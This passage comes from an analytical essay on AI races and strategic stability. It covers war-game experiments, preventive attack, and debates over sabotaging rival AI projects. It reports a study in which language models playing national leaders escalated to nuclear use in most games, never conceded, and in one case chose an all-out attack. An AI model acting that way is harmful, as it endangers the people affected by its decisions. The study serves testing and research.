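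No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 9 per cent of all teams did, and all of them had an exploit. That is only about nine or ten teams, but if half the teams had an exploit and it made no difference, the chance that all nine nuclear attacks would come from those teams is about one in 500. The gap between 21 and 11 per cent is much weaker evidence, because it probably amounts to about three teams.

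Counting only nuclear attacks understates how often teams struck first, because the cyberattack was also a first strike. In the second scenario, more than four-fifths of the teams with an exploit carried out the cyberattack. Of the forty-three teams that described counterforce in their written plans, twenty relied on the cyberattack, nineteen combined it with other attacks on the rival's nuclear forces, and only four planned such attacks without it. Many players saw the cyberattack as less escalatory than the alternatives, partly because it was covert. This supports the suspicion that leaders would find a nearly bloodless disarming strike easier to order than Kaysen's bombing raid.

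Among players whose team had only the vulnerability, 60 per cent in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second said it made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their weapons would work. Schneider and colleagues treat this as evidence against the theory that fear leads to preemptive attack. However, these teams are a poor test of Schelling's reciprocal fear, because they had no special means of disarming the rival to escape retaliation.

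Teams with both an exploit and a vulnerability are a better test. In the first scenario, they used the exploit about half as often as teams with no vulnerability, and 23 per cent said the vulnerability had restrained their use of cyberattacks. In the second, when the rival seemed close to attacking, nearly all used the exploit. This is roughly what the payoff table for a disarming technology predicts for a state that expects an attack.

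Vulnerable teams also looked for ways to make sure their weapons would still fire. Many let lower-level commanders launch or automated the decision, according to Schneider and colleagues, who report no rate. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons if an attack on the command system succeeded, and planned to tell the rival so. If that team had faced a rival with an exploit, a cyberattack, which players regarded as the milder option, could have started a nuclear war. The experiment could not show this because each team wrote a plan and no live opponent responded.

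Schneider and colleagues conclude that overconfidence in the exploit was more dangerous than fear of the vulnerability. Players trusted the exploit more than they worried about the vulnerability, although the two briefings used nearly identical language. But the researchers had told players in the briefing that the exploit would probably work, so teams that relied on it were only believing what they had been told. Better evidence of overconfidence is that, in the second scenario, just over 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans anyway.

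The researchers made the exploit more powerful than they considered realistic. A single attack could disable a whole arsenal only if its command system were highly centralised and had very few backups. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* argues that such centralisation can itself create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation.

Merely telling players that a rival has advanced AI may have much less effect. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes randomised crisis games held in early 2023 for people with at least ten years of national security experience. Players received different information about how far a rival great power had built AI into its national security institutions, but the differences had no observable effect on their strategy. Unlike an exploit, a rival's general level of AI doesn't give a team something to do. The result is nearly four years old, and players might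 react differently now that they have seen what AI can do.

### What officials might do about a rival's AI project

RAND's Day After AGI exercises deal directly with artificial general intelligence. Rich Girven of RAND describes 52 two-hour runs of nine scenarios, played by policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. The total of more than 1,400 player hours implies about thirteen people per run. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now reports hundreds of simulations.

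*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of Two Moonshots, the most relevant scenario. Players advise the American president, and a facilitator acts as the national security adviser. The players first learn from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching artificial general intelligence within twelve months. Then a leading American company says it has already achieved this and asks for direct government support.

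Players often recommended investing more capital and relaxing energy regulations to speed up American companies. They also saw opportunities to give AI laboratories access to sensitive or classified data. Players who thought the technology would bring a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. They were also more willing to consider steps that might help American AI but destabilise relations with China.

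Players' recommendations also depended on their beliefs about safety. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up the American effort or hindering the Chinese one. Those who emphasised the safety risks were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. The race models predict a similar split.

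These results show which beliefs and recommendations went together, but not which caused which. The players already had opinions about China and AI, and someone who wanted to confront China might have played down the safety risks for that reason. RAND could test whether beliefs about safety affect recommendations by telling some randomly chosen groups that the new system was probably safe and others that it probably wasn't.

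The players also had to judge whether the claims were true. The Chinese timetable might have been unrealistic, and the company had an interest in exaggerating its achievement. The players wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether the technology would give a lasting advantage, because otherwise a false claim could provoke the same aggressive response as a true one.

Two Moonshots is mainly about racing. The players' recommendations are therefore better evidence about first-mover advantage than about whether officials would order an attack.

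### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, a study from King's College London, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

The two imaginary countries loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had 1,944 nuclear warheads, and the other had 347 and a much larger army. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides simultaneously chose from thirty options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

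In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in a limited area. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, which lasted forty turns. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached each level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or above | Threat against cities or above | All-out nuclear attack |
|---|---|---|---|
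| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The figures in the first column may be slightly too high, because the ladder of options ranks a threat to destroy cities above an actual tactical strike. A model that made the threat without firing anything would still pass the lower threshold. The last column counts both deliberate and accidental all-out attacks. Gemini deliberately chose an all-out attack once. GPT-5.2 never chose one, but twice it chose a lesser step that a random accident, built into the game, turned into an all-out attack.

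The scoring helps explain why the models used nuclear weapons so often. The side that escalated further in a turn usually gained territory in proportion to the difference in escalation, and a large enough gain won the game. Nuclear attacks wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths and destroyed cities did not count against the winner. The models were given the results of earlier turns, but not the numbers behind the options. In most circumstances, the game therefore rewarded the side willing to escalate further, much as a technology that could disarm an opponent would. Secure nuclear forces would remove that reward.

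One scenario, First Strike, explicitly described such an advantage. Each model received a briefing that its opponent might launch within hours, that whoever struck first would "likely survive and dominate", and that hesitating meant annihilation. Two of the three all-out attacks happened in this scenario, and Gemini chose its attack by the fourth turn. Claude's reasoning in its game against Gemini was more sceptical and cited significant gaps in the intelligence. Claude opened by returning its forces to their starting positions and later won, without suffering the destruction that the briefing had predicted for a side that waited.

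Deadlines also seemed to matter. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17 per cent of its games and lost every game against the other models. With one, it crossed the threshold every time and won six games out of eight. In one game, its output described nuclear use as extremely dangerous but the alternative as "certain strategic defeat", which is much like the reasoning behind a preventive attack. But the games with deadlines also had different stories and stakes, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

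Eight of the thirty options involved a concession, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model ever chose one. The closest they came was a return to the starting positions, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices. Threats also did little to restrain opponents. The other side de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 actions at the nuclear level, which included threats and alerts.

The models' 95 per cent and the 9 per cent of human teams that used nuclear weapons in the cyber experiment do not by themselves show that models are more warlike than people. Each human team made one plan for the severe crisis, whereas Payne's games lasted almost sixteen turns on average, with two choices in each. Real choices are not independent, since a cabinet that refuses once will probably refuse again, but if every choice carried an independent 9 per cent chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least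 one use in a typical game would be about 95 per cent.

A fairer comparison gives models and human experts the same crisis. Payne cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues that did this with an imaginary crisis between the United States and China. It found that the models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario.

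### Whether a government would let a model decide

The obvious objection to Payne's study is that no government would let a language model decide whether to use nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) gives several reasons. The main one is that politicians do not give away the most important decision of their lives. An enemy might also manipulate the information a model receives, and there has never been a war between two nuclear-armed states in which both used nuclear weapons for it to learn from. American legislation for 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. In a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects, none concerned nuclear decisions.

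Payne agrees that nobody is proposing to let language models make nuclear decisions. This objection is convincing for a president calmly deciding whether to start a war, but less convincing for a government that fears losing the ability to respond. That fear led some of Schneider's teams to automate their retaliation. An automatic trigger is much simpler than a language model, but it also takes the final decision away from the leader. Payne also cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz (2025), which suggest that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control. If so, a government has a reason to automate its threats even though automation makes accidents more likely.

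A model could also influence the decision without making it. AI Frontiers argues that leaders would not blindly follow a machine's advice against their own judgement. But an adviser has most influence when a leader has little time and no settled view. Staff might also use models to summarise intelligence or draw up options, and the leader could then be choosing from a list that a model had narrowed.

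The study is useful for testing systems that might do this kind of work. A model that seems restrained in one crisis may not be restrained in another, so tests should include deadlines and imminent defeat. Payne suspects that training on human feedback made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate but did not forbid escalation, though outsiders cannot confirm this. Newer models have replaced all three models in the study and may behave differently. War on the Rocks praises the study's use of many turns and separate stages of reasoning, but warns against sweeping interpretations, such as the claim that AI in military systems will necessarily create dangerous new paths to escalation.

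### What hypothetical crises can establish

A randomised game is better at measuring the effect of a briefing than at predicting how often a real government would attack. In Schneider's experiment, no team that had a vulnerability and no exploit used nuclear weapons. But if there were about 28 such teams, the true rate could still be as high as about 10 per cent, which would be alarming in a real crisis. The difference between teams with and without an exploit is more trustworthy, because any bias in the scenario affected all of them.

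Payne's games show how strongly a scenario can influence the players. He reports that in every game about a rising and a declining power, models reasoned that they should act before the balance shifted, as theories of preventive war predict. But when Claude explained one such decision, it noted that the scenario "explicitly states this opportunity may not come again". Claude may have been repeating what it was told rather than arriving at a preventive motive on its own.

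Players may be bolder in a war game than in a real crisis because nobody dies. They may also be more cautious, since professionals may not want to look reckless in front of their colleagues. Groups can restrain their members too. One player who acted as head of state in Schneider's experiment reported being "overruled and impeached" for pushing to use nuclear weapons, though a real president might be harder to overrule.

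The short time players have to decide may matter more than the lack of real consequences. Schneider's players worked through both scenarios in about three hours, and RAND's exercises take two hours. Kennedy took four days to move from favoring an air strike on Cuba to choosing a blockade. A short game may therefore exaggerate how aggressive leaders would be in a slow crisis, but be fairly realistic for a crisis in which a technology left them only hours to decide.

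None of these studies gave players a lasting and reliable way to disarm a rival. The exploit in Schneider's game worked for an unknown time, RAND's players discussed a technology whose military value they had to guess, and Payne's First Strike briefing asserted an advantage without describing any weapon that would provide it. In a closer test, researchers would give every team the same disarming technology and randomly vary its reliability and how soon the rival would get it too. They could also tell some teams that using it carried a 1 per cent risk of a shared catastrophe, and tell others 20 per cent. If both groups were about equally willing to strike, warnings about safety would be unlikely to restrain a government that feared losing the race.

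## Whether rivals would attack before the technology is ready

A state developing a disarming technology may be in most danger just before it succeeds. Its rivals can still attack, but expect to be defenseless against it later. Powell uses models to explain why its promise of moderation might not stop them. Analysts disagree widely about how likely such an attack is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang at the high end and a group of RAND researchers at the low end.

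### What would make leaders attack

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), the RAND group's working paper, uses three scenarios to judge whether artificial general intelligence could lead to a preventive war. It rates the probability as low in absolute terms and finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on the technology than to prevent one. This is plausible because a state that already has the technology knows that it works and may be able to attack with it, whereas a state trying to stop a rival's project has to act on a forecast.

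The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, lists four variables, which Clark quotes in his AI research newsletter, *Import AI 430* (2025). The risk of attack depends on the shift in power that leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems. Conflict here includes extreme demands that the rival might make once it is stronger. The risk is highest when leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first mover's lead to last.

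A rough calculation shows how these variables combine. Let L be what a state would lose if its rival came to dominate it. Let a be the chance, as the state's leaders see it, that the rival's project would make domination possible, and h the chance that the rival would then go through with it. If an attack would stop the project with probability q and has an expected cost of C, it looks worthwhile when

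a × h × q × L > C.

Suppose L is 100 and an attack carries a one-in-ten chance of a nuclear war that would cost 300, so that C is 30. (The numbers are invented.)

| What the leaders believe | a | h | q | Expected gain from attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The technology and the rival's hostility are both uncertain | 50% | 50% | 50% | 12.5 |
| Both are nearly certain | 90% | 90% | 50% | 40.5 |
| Both are nearly certain, but the project is well protected | 90% | 90% | 30% | 24.3 |
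| The technology is nearly certain, the hostility less so | 90% | 60% | 50% | 27 |

Only the leaders in the second row would attack. They face the same technology and weapons as the leaders in the first row and differ only in what they believe. How bad leaders think a nuclear war would be matters just as much. If they thought it no worse than domination, C would fall to 10, and all four governments would attack.

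Clark points out a dilemma for anyone advising a government. Telling leaders how powerful AI may become could make them more likely to attack, but leaving them uninformed is also dangerous. Rendall and colleagues think that leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction may also underestimate the risk of losing control of AI.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival turn a lead in AI into domination. They hope this motive for attacking can become a source of stability, because a government that expects sabotage has less reason to bid for dominance. They call this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

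Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists the forms sabotage could take. The mildest is a cyberattack on a data centre or a model's training. A state could go further by hiring local criminals to cut cables, assassinating leading researchers or firing missiles at data centres and power supplies. At the extreme, it could explode a nuclear weapon high above the rival country to destroy electronics over a wide area.

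*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that AI projects are vulnerable to attacks by rivals. The most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that they are hard to build underground. Most laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

A rival, or even an ally, might also want to sabotage a project because it expects the developers to lose control of their system. The calculation above leaves out this motive, which is separate from the fear of domination. A government worried about a shared catastrophe would not be much reassured to learn that the leading state had no wish to dominate anyone, because well-intentioned developers could still lose control.

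### A threat to act first

The name MAIM deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, but the two work differently. Mazarr points out in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the Cold War was stable because neither side could carry out a successful first strike. MAIM, by contrast, depends on each side being able to disable the other's project before it is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference and compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They call such action preemption, but it is closer to prevention, because the target need not be about to attack anyone.

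In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney name seven features that make nuclear deterrence effective and argue that MAIM lacks or may lack each one. The table shows six of these contrasts.

| | Nuclear deterrence | Threatened sabotage of AI |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response | A nuclear attack | Progress that a rival finds threatening |
| Whether the trigger is visible | Sensors can see missiles coming | Projects may be hidden, and their abilities are hard to judge |
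| Whether the attacker is known | Usually | Often not |
| Whether the response works | Very probably | Uncertain |
| Whether the technology could escape control | Very unlikely | Plausible |
| Whether both sides understand the arrangement | Yes | Not yet |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics should not judge MAIM by the standards of retaliation. A government may avoid a risky project because it expects someone to sabotage it, even if it would never learn who did. This answers the objection about identifying the attacker, but a rival still has to decide when to act. It may start a conflict over a harmless project if it acts too early, or face a state that can already disarm it if it waits too long. A nuclear power with secure forces can avoid this choice by waiting until someone attacks.

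### Where to draw the line

Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems design their own successors without human help. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects that this is about the last point at which a rival could react. He also doubts that outsiders could see the line being crossed. AI abilities advance broadly, so a model built to write ordinary software will probably also be better at AI research. Developers struggle to predict what a new model can do, and its abilities may grow after training ends.

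A state could also approach the line in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the early stages of an intelligence explosion may already be visible, since AI coding agents are now crucial to AI engineering. A foreign intelligence service would have to distinguish a laboratory where AI does most of the research from one where it does all of it.

Whether rivals could stop a recursion also depends on how long it takes. Abecassis thinks it might be over too quickly for them to respond, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have it taking months or years. If it took six months, a rival that needed two months to detect it and one to decide what to do would have three left for sabotage. If it took three weeks, it would be over before the rival detected it.

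Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, but they have never said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threat by taking down the power grid. Delaney gives the similar example of Russia, which does not know exactly what its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot one down, but would probably be bolder if it were sure that none would fire. These comparisons are useful but incomplete, because a laboratory could cross a vague line in AI research without anyone outside knowing, while everyone would notice a national blackout.

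Inspections would help, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand them. MIRI calls this circular, because a rival would need inspections to detect a violation, and it cannot credibly threaten to punish violations it cannot detect. Espionage could partly replace inspections. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very probably steal an American model, and a state able to do that can presumably learn a good deal about what the model does. Espionage would stop working if laboratories became much more secure.

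Abecassis would draw the line earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres. Rivals could monitor factories and large buildings more easily than research, but the world would wait longer for some of the benefits of AI.

### Whether sabotage would stop a determined state

Critics at RAND doubt that sabotage could do enough damage. Mazarr, summarising an earlier commentary he wrote with two colleagues, says that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. A state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked might also be able to block the attack.

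MIRI points to Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges but probably affected only about 11 per cent of the machines it could have reached. If AI progress depended only on computing power, losing 11 per cent of that power would stretch a twelve-month project to about thirteen and a half months. Delaying the project by six months would require destroying a third of its computing power and preventing the owner from replacing it. Abecassis adds that in two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects. The sabotage slowed development, but he has not yet seen a game in which development stopped.

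Hendrycks and Khoja answer that protecting a project also takes time and money, so the threat of sabotage slows a racer even if nobody carries it out. A delay might be all a rival needs. Wildeford and Delaney describe China as about six months behind the United States between 2022 and 2025. A six-month delay would close a gap of that size if China's own projects continued undisturbed. If the two sides sabotaged each other equally, as players tended to do in the exercises, the gap would remain.

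The threat of sabotage might not deter a state from pursuing the technology, even if the sabotage would work. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argue that a state that halts its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is destroyed, so it has little reason to halt. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that rivals can limit their threats to the riskiest methods, such as an intelligence recursion, and so push the state towards safer ones.

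The reply works only if the state has something to lose. Suppose an ordinary AI programme is worth 10, a successful bid for dominance is worth 100, and a state whose bid fails loses its programme and gets nothing. The state should then bid only if its chance of success is above 10 per cent. But if rivals also forbade most ordinary development, leaving a programme worth 2, any chance above 2 per cent would be enough. Abecassis's earlier line would be easier to monitor but would need much stricter enforcement, because it would leave the state with less to lose.

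### Whether a government would dare

Fear of retaliation might also deter the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. This complicates Hendrycks and Khoja's argument, because the American warnings they cite to show that vague threats work also give China a reason not to sabotage American AI.

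A saboteur could reduce the danger by acting covertly and starting with small attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a saboteur can use early attacks to warn a state that it has gone too far. But the victim can learn where the line is only if it can work out who attacked and why, which is harder the more deniable the sabotage is.

Rehman and colleagues call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a bid for total dominance is the real aggression and that sabotaging it is self-defence. General Anderson made much the same argument for attacking the Soviet Union. Hendrycks and Khoja try to limit their argument to extreme cases, but each rival would decide for itself which projects were bids for dominance.

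Mazarr and his colleagues warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other with near paranoia and may misread what it sees. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that any race to superintelligence would create these tensions, and that agreed steps of escalation, continuing talks and verification would make them easier to manage. Their point about talks and verification is fair, but a doctrine of sabotage also gives each side a reason to prepare attacks in peacetime. A government that discovers such preparations may think that war has begun.

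Critics also question whether leaders would recognise the danger in time. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies need little justification to spy on foreign AI projects or prepare cyberattacks against them. The means of attack would therefore probably be ready, but a president or party leader would still have to order an attack on something that, as Wildeford and Delaney observe, most people regard as normal business.

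A war over something else could remove a rival's reluctance to attack. Rendall and colleagues note that Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and that an AI race could make a crisis over the island more likely to end in war. Delaney thinks attacks on American AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish if fighting over Taiwan had already begun. Russia might have more reason to attack than China does, because Russia cannot otherwise compete in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country in that position might prefer open war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

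### One estimate of the odds

Delaney puts numbers on the sequence, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He sees a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China expects this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it will attack and delay American AI by at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is

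0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252, or about 25 per cent.

Delaney describes the steps as "largely independent", though they do not need to be, because he words each figure to assume that the earlier steps have happened. But he also says that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back hard. The result therefore depends on whether the last 60 per cent describes American governments in general or only those that China would choose to attack.

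Suppose 60 per cent of possible American governments would back down. If China could usually tell which kind it faced, it might attack in 90 per cent of the cases where the United States would back down and 15 per cent of those where it would not. China would still attack 60 per cent of the time, but the overall figure would rise from 25 to 38 per cent. The 25 per cent figure could also be too high. Defiant governments might frighten China more, so that it attacked in 75 per cent of the cases where the United States would not back down and 50 per cent of those where it would. The overall figure would then be 21 per cent.

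Small changes to the three estimates matter about as much. Lowering each by ten percentage points gives 15 per cent, and raising each by ten gives 39 per cent.

The 25 per cent figure is the chance that sabotage makes the United States back down. Delaney's numbers also imply a 42 per cent chance that China carries out damaging attacks, and a 17 per cent chance that it does so but the United States refuses to back down. These figures look far higher than RAND's low probability of preventive war, but Delaney counts cyberattacks, which might never lead to war. His second step also requires an actual attack, so the estimate omits cases where the threat alone persuades the United States not to race, which would be the clearest success for deterrence.

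### Reassurance, resilience and plans for a strike

A leading state could instead try to give its rivals less reason to attack. Patell and Guest explore a policy of restraint, in which the United States would try to convince other countries that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it the power to do so. Lowering h from 90 to 60 per cent was enough to prevent an attack in the earlier calculation.

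One method is to make a promise that carries a penalty for breaking it. The penalty would have to exceed everything an aggressive government could gain from domination. Patell and Guest doubt that ordinary penalties would be large enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking his word to an adversary, and a financial penalty that seems enormous today could look trivial after an AI boom.

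A more ambitious method is a "foreclosure guarantee", an action that would make it very hard or impossible for the United States to destroy its rivals. Patell and Guest also discuss writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that govern how AI systems behave. Delaney imagines a system that refuses to help overthrow foreign governments and blocks any attempt to build another system without the same safeguard. He suspects that Washington would not want to constrain itself that much. A rival would also need some way to check that the safeguard was real.

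Reassurance may not have to last forever, since, as Patell and Guest point out, a rival that expects to catch up needs to trust the United States only until it does. However, the US government's promises would have to cover private companies. Chinese military researchers treated the achievements of Google DeepMind, whose AlphaGo program had mastered the board game Go, as an extension of American state power.

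Mazarr would have both countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He would combine this with better intelligence, continued investment and, above all, resilience, which means dispersing, concealing and defending AI infrastructure so that no attack could cripple it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasises resilience, along with ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster during the transition, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

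Resilience lowers q, and in the earlier calculation a fall from 50 to 30 per cent was enough to prevent an attack. But resilience takes time to build. If convinced leaders learn that new defences will cut their chance of success from 50 to 20 per cent next year, their expected gain from attacking will fall from 40.5 to 16.2, well below the cost of 30, so they have a reason to attack this year. A state could reduce this danger by reassuring its rivals while it builds defences, or by building them before its rivals feel threatened.

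Resilience also conflicts with MAIM, which requires AI projects to stay vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja warn against protecting projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should want data centres in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people, and should not want the strongest possible cybersecurity. The better policy depends partly on how superintelligence arrives. Mazarr expects it to come in many small, uneven steps, so that no single moment offers complete dominance. If he is right, protecting AI projects does rivals little harm, but if a recursion is possible, the same protection could shield a bid for dominance.

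Delaney also suggests to supporters of MAIM that governments prepare contingency plans for attacking a rival's AI projects, so that leaders who suddenly decide to stop one have better options. An attack planned in advance could be more limited than one improvised in a crisis, but Kaysen's 1961 study suggests that a smaller attack is also easier to contemplate. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the United States would protect and conceal its projects and commit to massive retaliation against sabotage. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without clear agreement about red lines.

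*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) concludes that shared risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation could create conditions for cooperation to limit the technology's spread. The earlier race models led to a similar conclusion.

### What governments have done so far

American action against Iran's nuclear programme, like earlier attacks on such programmes, targeted a country that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. It is therefore weak evidence that China would attack American data centres or that the United States would attack Chinese ones.

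The United States and China have responded to each other's AI with measures milder than attack. In April 2025 MIRI asked why neither had yet gone beyond export controls to threats or sabotage. Mazarr offered a likely answer in early 2026, which was that neither government seemed to expect a sudden and decisive moment. American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay ahead. By most accounts, Chinese experts saw a gradual contest in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model. Covert sabotage may have happened without becoming public, so the lack of known attacks is only partial evidence of restraint.

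Some American statements suggest a stronger belief in a decisive lead. In 2024, a congressional commission recommended that the United States start a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire artificial general intelligence. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's later claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and note that he insists the United States will stay ahead of China. They add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

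If American leaders mean such statements literally, they hold some of the beliefs that the RAND researchers consider most dangerous. Chinese leaders might also take the statements literally, whatever the Americans meant. Mazarr concedes that the present calm could end if a single threshold came into view and forced either side to consider that it might suffer strategic defeat.

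## What controlling parties have believed about safety

Secure nuclear forces restrain a rival no matter how safe it thinks its own technology is. Suppose a government expects to gain 50 by dominating its rival, to lose 900 if the rival retaliates and to lose 1,000 in a shared catastrophe. If retaliation is certain, trying to dominate looks bad even to a government that sees no chance of a catastrophe. If the rival cannot retaliate and waiting is worth 0, trying looks worthwhile whenever the government puts the chance of catastrophe below 50/1,050, or about 4.8 per cent. A government that puts it at 2 per cent expects to gain 29 and so goes ahead, even if the chance is really 20 per cent and the expected result is a loss of 160.

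In this example, the controlling party faces no threat of retaliation, so the main restraint left is its own estimate of the danger, and an error in that estimate directly affects the outcome. Real governments are also restrained by moral objections, domestic politics and allies, all of which influenced American decisions about preventive war in the 1940s and 1950s. But the moral objection would be weaker if an attack were nearly bloodless. Voters and allies would have good reason to object to a technology that might kill them too, but they would probably depend on the controlling party to tell them about the danger.

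### Whether the first atomic bomb would ignite the air

In the summer of 1942 the physicist Robert Oppenheimer gathered a small group in Berkeley, California, to work out how to build an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, suggested that the explosion might heat the air so much that nitrogen nuclei would begin to fuse. Fusion releases energy, which would heat the surrounding air, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Hydrogen in the oceans might fuse too. Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to travel to Michigan to consult Arthur Compton, who was overseeing the bomb research.

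Hans Bethe, another member of the group, checked Teller's calculations and soon found unjustified assumptions in them. A fusion reaction can spread only if the burning gas gains energy faster than it loses it. Very hot electrons give off radiation, which escapes from the heated region and cools it. Bethe concluded that these losses would stop the reaction.

Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the bomb, set out the full argument in report LA-602, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse at such temperatures, so the three assumed a rate about as high as physics allowed. Even at that rate, the air would lose energy faster than fusion produced it, whatever the temperature. They still called further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.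 The report is dated August 1946, thirteen months after the first atomic explosion, the Trinity test of 16 July 1945, but physicists had worked on the question well before the test.

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton. By her account, he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. LA-602 contains no such probability, since it compares energy gains with energy losses. Bethe wrote in 1976 that ignition was impossible, not merely improbable. Buck may have misunderstood Compton, or he may have been putting a number on a general feeling. If the limit was real, it was less strict than it sounds, because with about 2.3 billion people alive, a three-in-a-million risk means about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations.

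A very low risk estimate is also reliable only if the calculation behind it is sound. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explain this in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Suppose a calculation puts the risk at three in a million, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the calculation is badly flawed, in which case the risk is 1 per cent. The possible flaw adds ten in a million, which is most of the total risk of about thirteen in a million.

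A handful of scientists made the judgement. Robert Serber of the Berkeley group recalled that the question got into a document sent to Washington and that officials kept asking about it, so the government had at least heard of the danger. But no legislature debated it, nobody consulted the rest of the world, and the army did not warn people living near the test site about the explosion.

Compton wrote in his 1956 memoir that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. He considered defeat much better than a shared catastrophe, and in the race models this belief restrains a state more than any other. Germany had surrendered ten weeks before the Trinity test, so the fear of Germany that had prompted the project could no longer justify any risk.

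The physicists' estimate was sound. But the good result is weak evidence that such decisions usually go well, because it is a single case and nobody would have survived to record a bad one.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but it produced 15. They had counted on the lithium-6 in the fuel to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, and had treated lithium-7, which made up about 60 per cent of the lithium, as almost inert. In the explosion, fast neutrons split the lithium-7 as well, releasing more tritium and more neutrons, which caused more fusion and fission.

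Fallout spread much further than planners had expected, partly because of the wind. The United States evacuated more than 200 Marshall Islanders. The fallout also reached a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of its 23 crew members died that September.

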